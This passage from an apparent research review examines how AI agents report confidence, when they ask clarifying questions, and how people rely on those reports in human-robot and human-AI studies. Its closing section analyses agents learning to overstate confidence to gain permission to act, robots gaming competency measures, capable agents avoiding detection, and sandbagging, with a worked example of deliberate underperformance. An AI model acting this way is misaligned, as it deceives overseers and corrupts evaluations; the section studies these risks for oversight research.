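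The number of model calls depends heavily on the confidence threshold below which the agent reflects. In a test on household tasks with the full history available, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.9 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 36% to 77%, apparently because the agent's stated confidence often fell between those two values. This doubled the number of model calls, while success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Raising the threshold again, to 0.95, lowered success slightly.

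### Whether agents ask when information is missing

An agent cannot work out a fact that only the user knows, however long it reflects. Language models often fail to ask for such facts, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests that this is because their training mainly teaches them to answer questions. When they do ask, their questions tend to be generic. The paper proposes rewarding a model for questions that reduce its uncertainty.

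A fair test must include tasks in which the agent should go ahead, because otherwise an agent that always asked would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each task in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. It cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Models differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on workplace tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude's came 50% of the way through, so they had often done a lot of work before finding out what the user wanted.

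Newer models still rarely ask questions, and when they do, they often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

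In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that users' answers never conflict with the task.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents look for the facts that matter. They gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The missing facts included some that would change the best plan and others, similarly worded, that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Under the earlier formula, a question about a fact that can't change the plan has no value, so much of the agents' questioning was wasted. With facts missing, 58% to 98% of their initial plans were unworkable, compared with 5%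 to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

Anthropic examined 500,000 real-world sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it needs help. But Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks.

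Claude also classified why Claude Code stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or access (12%) and getting approval before an action (11%). The reasons listed did not include a low chance of success.

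## How people use an agent's stated confidence

A self-driving delivery truck can correctly estimate that it has a 30% chance of completing a job and still be sent out, because the dispatcher might not see the estimate, might not understand it, or might decide to send the truck anyway.

### From the estimate to the decision

Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) describe a four-stage cycle in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. In their example, a robot fills bins with bolts and screws for a person who builds gearboxes. The table lists some of what researchers can measure at each stage.

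| Stage | In the example | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The robot estimates whether it can fill the bin in time | How well its uncertainty matches its performance, predicted against actual completion time, how often someone has to intervene |
| Communication | The robot tells the person | What the message contains, how long and cluttered it is, how long it takes to send |
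| Human understanding | The person works out what to expect | Whether the person notices the message, understands it and can predict what will happen |
| The robot's reading of the person | The robot infers what the person wants and has understood | How well it predicts the person's behaviour, how often the person corrects it, the person's workload and trust |

The last stage leads back to an earlier one. If the person makes the task easier, the robot should estimate its chances again. If the person asks what the message meant, the robot can keep its estimate and explain it differently.

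Scores such as the Brier score and AUROC measure only the self-assessment stage, so a robot can score perfectly on them and still send a message that nobody understands.

Language model agents often report their work poorly. Many users rely mainly on the agent's own report, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that these reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents had taken. A useful report can leave out most steps, but these mainly described outcomes and gave readers little evidence for judging how the agents had reached them.

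### Experiments with robots' reports

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. They saw a map and decided whether to send the truck. Some also saw a description in words of the truck's outcome score, its solver quality score or both. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little for cancelling. People who saw both scores did significantly better than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more.

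*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid of 31 by 8 squares. Most of the grid was hidden until the robot explored it. People could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive itself, or they could abort the task. Falling into a crater ended the task. Debris sent the robot off course, but only when it was driving itself.

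The person started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for every move they made themselves, so driving 30 squares by hand lost as many points as aborting. Between aborting and letting the robot drive, aborting was better when the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this rating on 100 simulations of the task for some participants and picked it at random for others. Every participant also did tasks without a confidence report. Some participants had a robot that drove well, while others had one that chose its moves at random half the time.

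To measure who was in control, Conlon and colleagues calculated

control proportion = (R − H) / (R + H)

where R is the number of moves the robot made and H is the number the person made. The result is 1 if the robot did all the driving and −1 if the person did. If the robot made 30 moves and the person made 10, it is 0.5.

People failed significantly less often with reports based on simulations than with no report. They also aborted more tasks with a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted tasks rather than successes. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reports' accuracy. Their test also treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

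People took over more of the driving when the robot reported low confidence. But they tended to follow the reports, accurate or not, so a bad self-assessment could easily mislead them. Even the reports based on simulations were probably too optimistic for the robots that drove badly, because the simulations appear to have assumed good driving.

The robot's driving affected trust much more than its reports did. People trusted the robot that drove well about one standard deviation more than the one that drove badly. Reports based on simulations raised trust only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The reports may still have worked, because a good report should raise trust on easy tasks and lower it on hard ones, which might leave the average unchanged.

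*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) is an online study of people supervising a robot in a navigation task. Reports of the robot's confidence improved performance, helped people choose when to rely on the robot and increased their trust in it.

In 2024, Conlon and colleagues demonstrated ET-GOA, the method that reassesses the robot's chances after a surprise, on a real robot with a human supervisor. In ten runs, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who already knew how the system worked, so the demonstration shows that the system can support this kind of handover, but not that an ordinary supervisor would respond correctly.

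The online tasks were also short, and participants who made a mistake lost only part of a small bonus. A person who supervises real robots for hours might stop reading the reports, or might learn from experience which ones to ignore.

### Numbers, wording and explanations

Experiments with language models have been less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but the display of the model's uncertainty differed between groups.

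| Display of uncertainty | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading made people agree with the model more often, though its answers were no better. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They opened a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

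The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with good scores, because language models are often overconfident when wrong. The scores may therefore have contained little useful information. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that seeing an AI system's confidence did help people follow its correct suggestions and reject its incorrect ones.

Many agents express confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard geography questions and the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". People chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied heavily on confidently worded answers and less on hedged ones. The same people ignored expressions of doubt more often in Japanese than in English, so a direct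 translation can change how much people rely on an answer.

Confident wording was a poor guide to accuracy. On exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on answers that express no level of confidence than on confident ones. People may therefore trust an agent that just reports "Done" more than one that says it is fairly sure.

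Explanations often make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the system had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations also raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

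Explaining a system's uncertainty may not change how confident people are in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations made no difference to that confidence. People were slightly more confident when the system was more certain, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a single answer because the error can be in any of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. People could inspect the agent's steps, but 10 of the 12 attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer.

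The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The study had only 12 participants, so these effects are uncertain. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reported a similar result, in which an editable diagram may have made people more willing to hand over control but didn't make that willingness match their trust more closely.

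### When the stated confidence is wrong

People can learn to correct for an overconfident system if they see enough of its results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. The system was right half the time, and people found out after each judgement whether it was correct.

| The system's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten | Correct judgements, last ten |
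|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the same kind of formula as Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the log-odds of the stated confidence. The stretch reflects how strongly a person responds to changes in the system's confidence, and the shift reflects general trust in the system. At first, people treated a stated 50% as about a 65% chance, but by the end, people with the overconfident system treated it as about a 13% chance.

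When confidence was reversed, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

This was unusually easy to learn because the confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents made before a task had an AUROC of at most 0.64, so someone who learned to discount them would still struggle to tell which tasks would fail. Feedback is also rarely so quick. An engineer, for example, might not find a fault in a patch for weeks, if at all.

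*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI system states. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure. Working with a system that states 90% confidence will tend to make them more overconfident. If they felt only 50% sure, a small shift may bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, but a large one will make them overconfident.

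An agent's stated confidence could affect whether people hand over a task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reported that people delegate more when they think the system is accurate and less when they are confident in themselves. A high stated confidence could therefore encourage delegation by making the system seem accurate, but it could also discourage delegation by making people surer of themselves.

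### Directing human review

An agent's stated confidence can help people decide what to check when they can't check everything. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 patches, 100 of them faulty, and reviewers have time to check 200. Assume they recognize every faulty patch they check. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 faulty patches. If the 200 patches with the lowest confidence include 60 of the faulty ones, checking those will find three times as many.

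The other 40 faults are in patches that nobody checks because the agent was more confident about them. The reviewers could instead check the 150 patches with the lowest confidence, which might contain 50 faults, and a random 50 of the remaining 850. They would find about 53 faults instead of 60, but they could use the random sample to estimate that roughly 6% of the higher-confidence patches were faulty. They couldn't learn this by checking only the lowest-confidence patches.

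Agents can be highly confident in many of the attempts that fail. People who checked only the patches that Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents rated below 70% would have missed 72% of the faulty ones.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using confidence to decide what to verify, not as evidence that an answer is true. It found that equivalent requests for confidence could produce scores for the same answer that fell on opposite sides of a threshold. A team that relies on a threshold should therefore keep the wording of the request fixed and retest the threshold if it changes.

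Asking the agent again is a weak check because it may repeat the same error. Running tests the agent didn't write, or looking up a refund in the bank's records, can expose the error.

Human review can also weaken over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more of the code, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This pattern is consistent with less careful checking, though some reviewers may have learned which problems were harmless.

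### Incentives and misuse

If an agent's stated confidence determines whether it may act, training can teach it to overstate that confidence. Suppose an agent may act only if it states at least an 80% chance of success, and earns 1 point for each task it completes. On a task where its true chance is 70%, stating 70% earns nothing, while stating 80% earns an average of 0.7 points. Adding a Brier reward for accurate estimates would barely help, because overstating would reduce that reward by an average of only (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01 points. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so the agent can learn to overstate without intending to deceive. Developers could remove this incentive by letting the agent act during training regardless of the confidence it states.

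Israelsen and colleagues warn that a robot that plans with explicit rewards could exploit loopholes in the standard for judging its competency, especially if that standard depends only on the robot's own rewards. For example, a truck that earned points for every junction it passed could meet a points target by driving in circles. They therefore want independent measures of both the robot's predictions and its performance.

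Better self-knowledge can also make a harmful agent more capable. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at something harmful may lead to detection. An agent that can predict its failures could avoid those attempts, whether a person is misusing it or it is pursuing aims of its own.

Barkan and colleagues also discuss *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. To reach a particular score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose its target is 50 out of 100 and it predicts it can answer 80, but it can answer only 60 of those. If it tries 50 of the 80 and deliberately gets the rest wrong, it will score about 38. The researchers think evaluators would probably notice such a shortfall in the models in the study.

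Overconfidence therefore limits some risks from current models, but training them to give supervisors more useful estimates would weaken that limit. Barkan and colleagues think calibration could improve rapidly and recommend that researchers keep measuring it. Their experiments used ordinary programming tasks, so they don't show how well models can predict their success at harmful ones.
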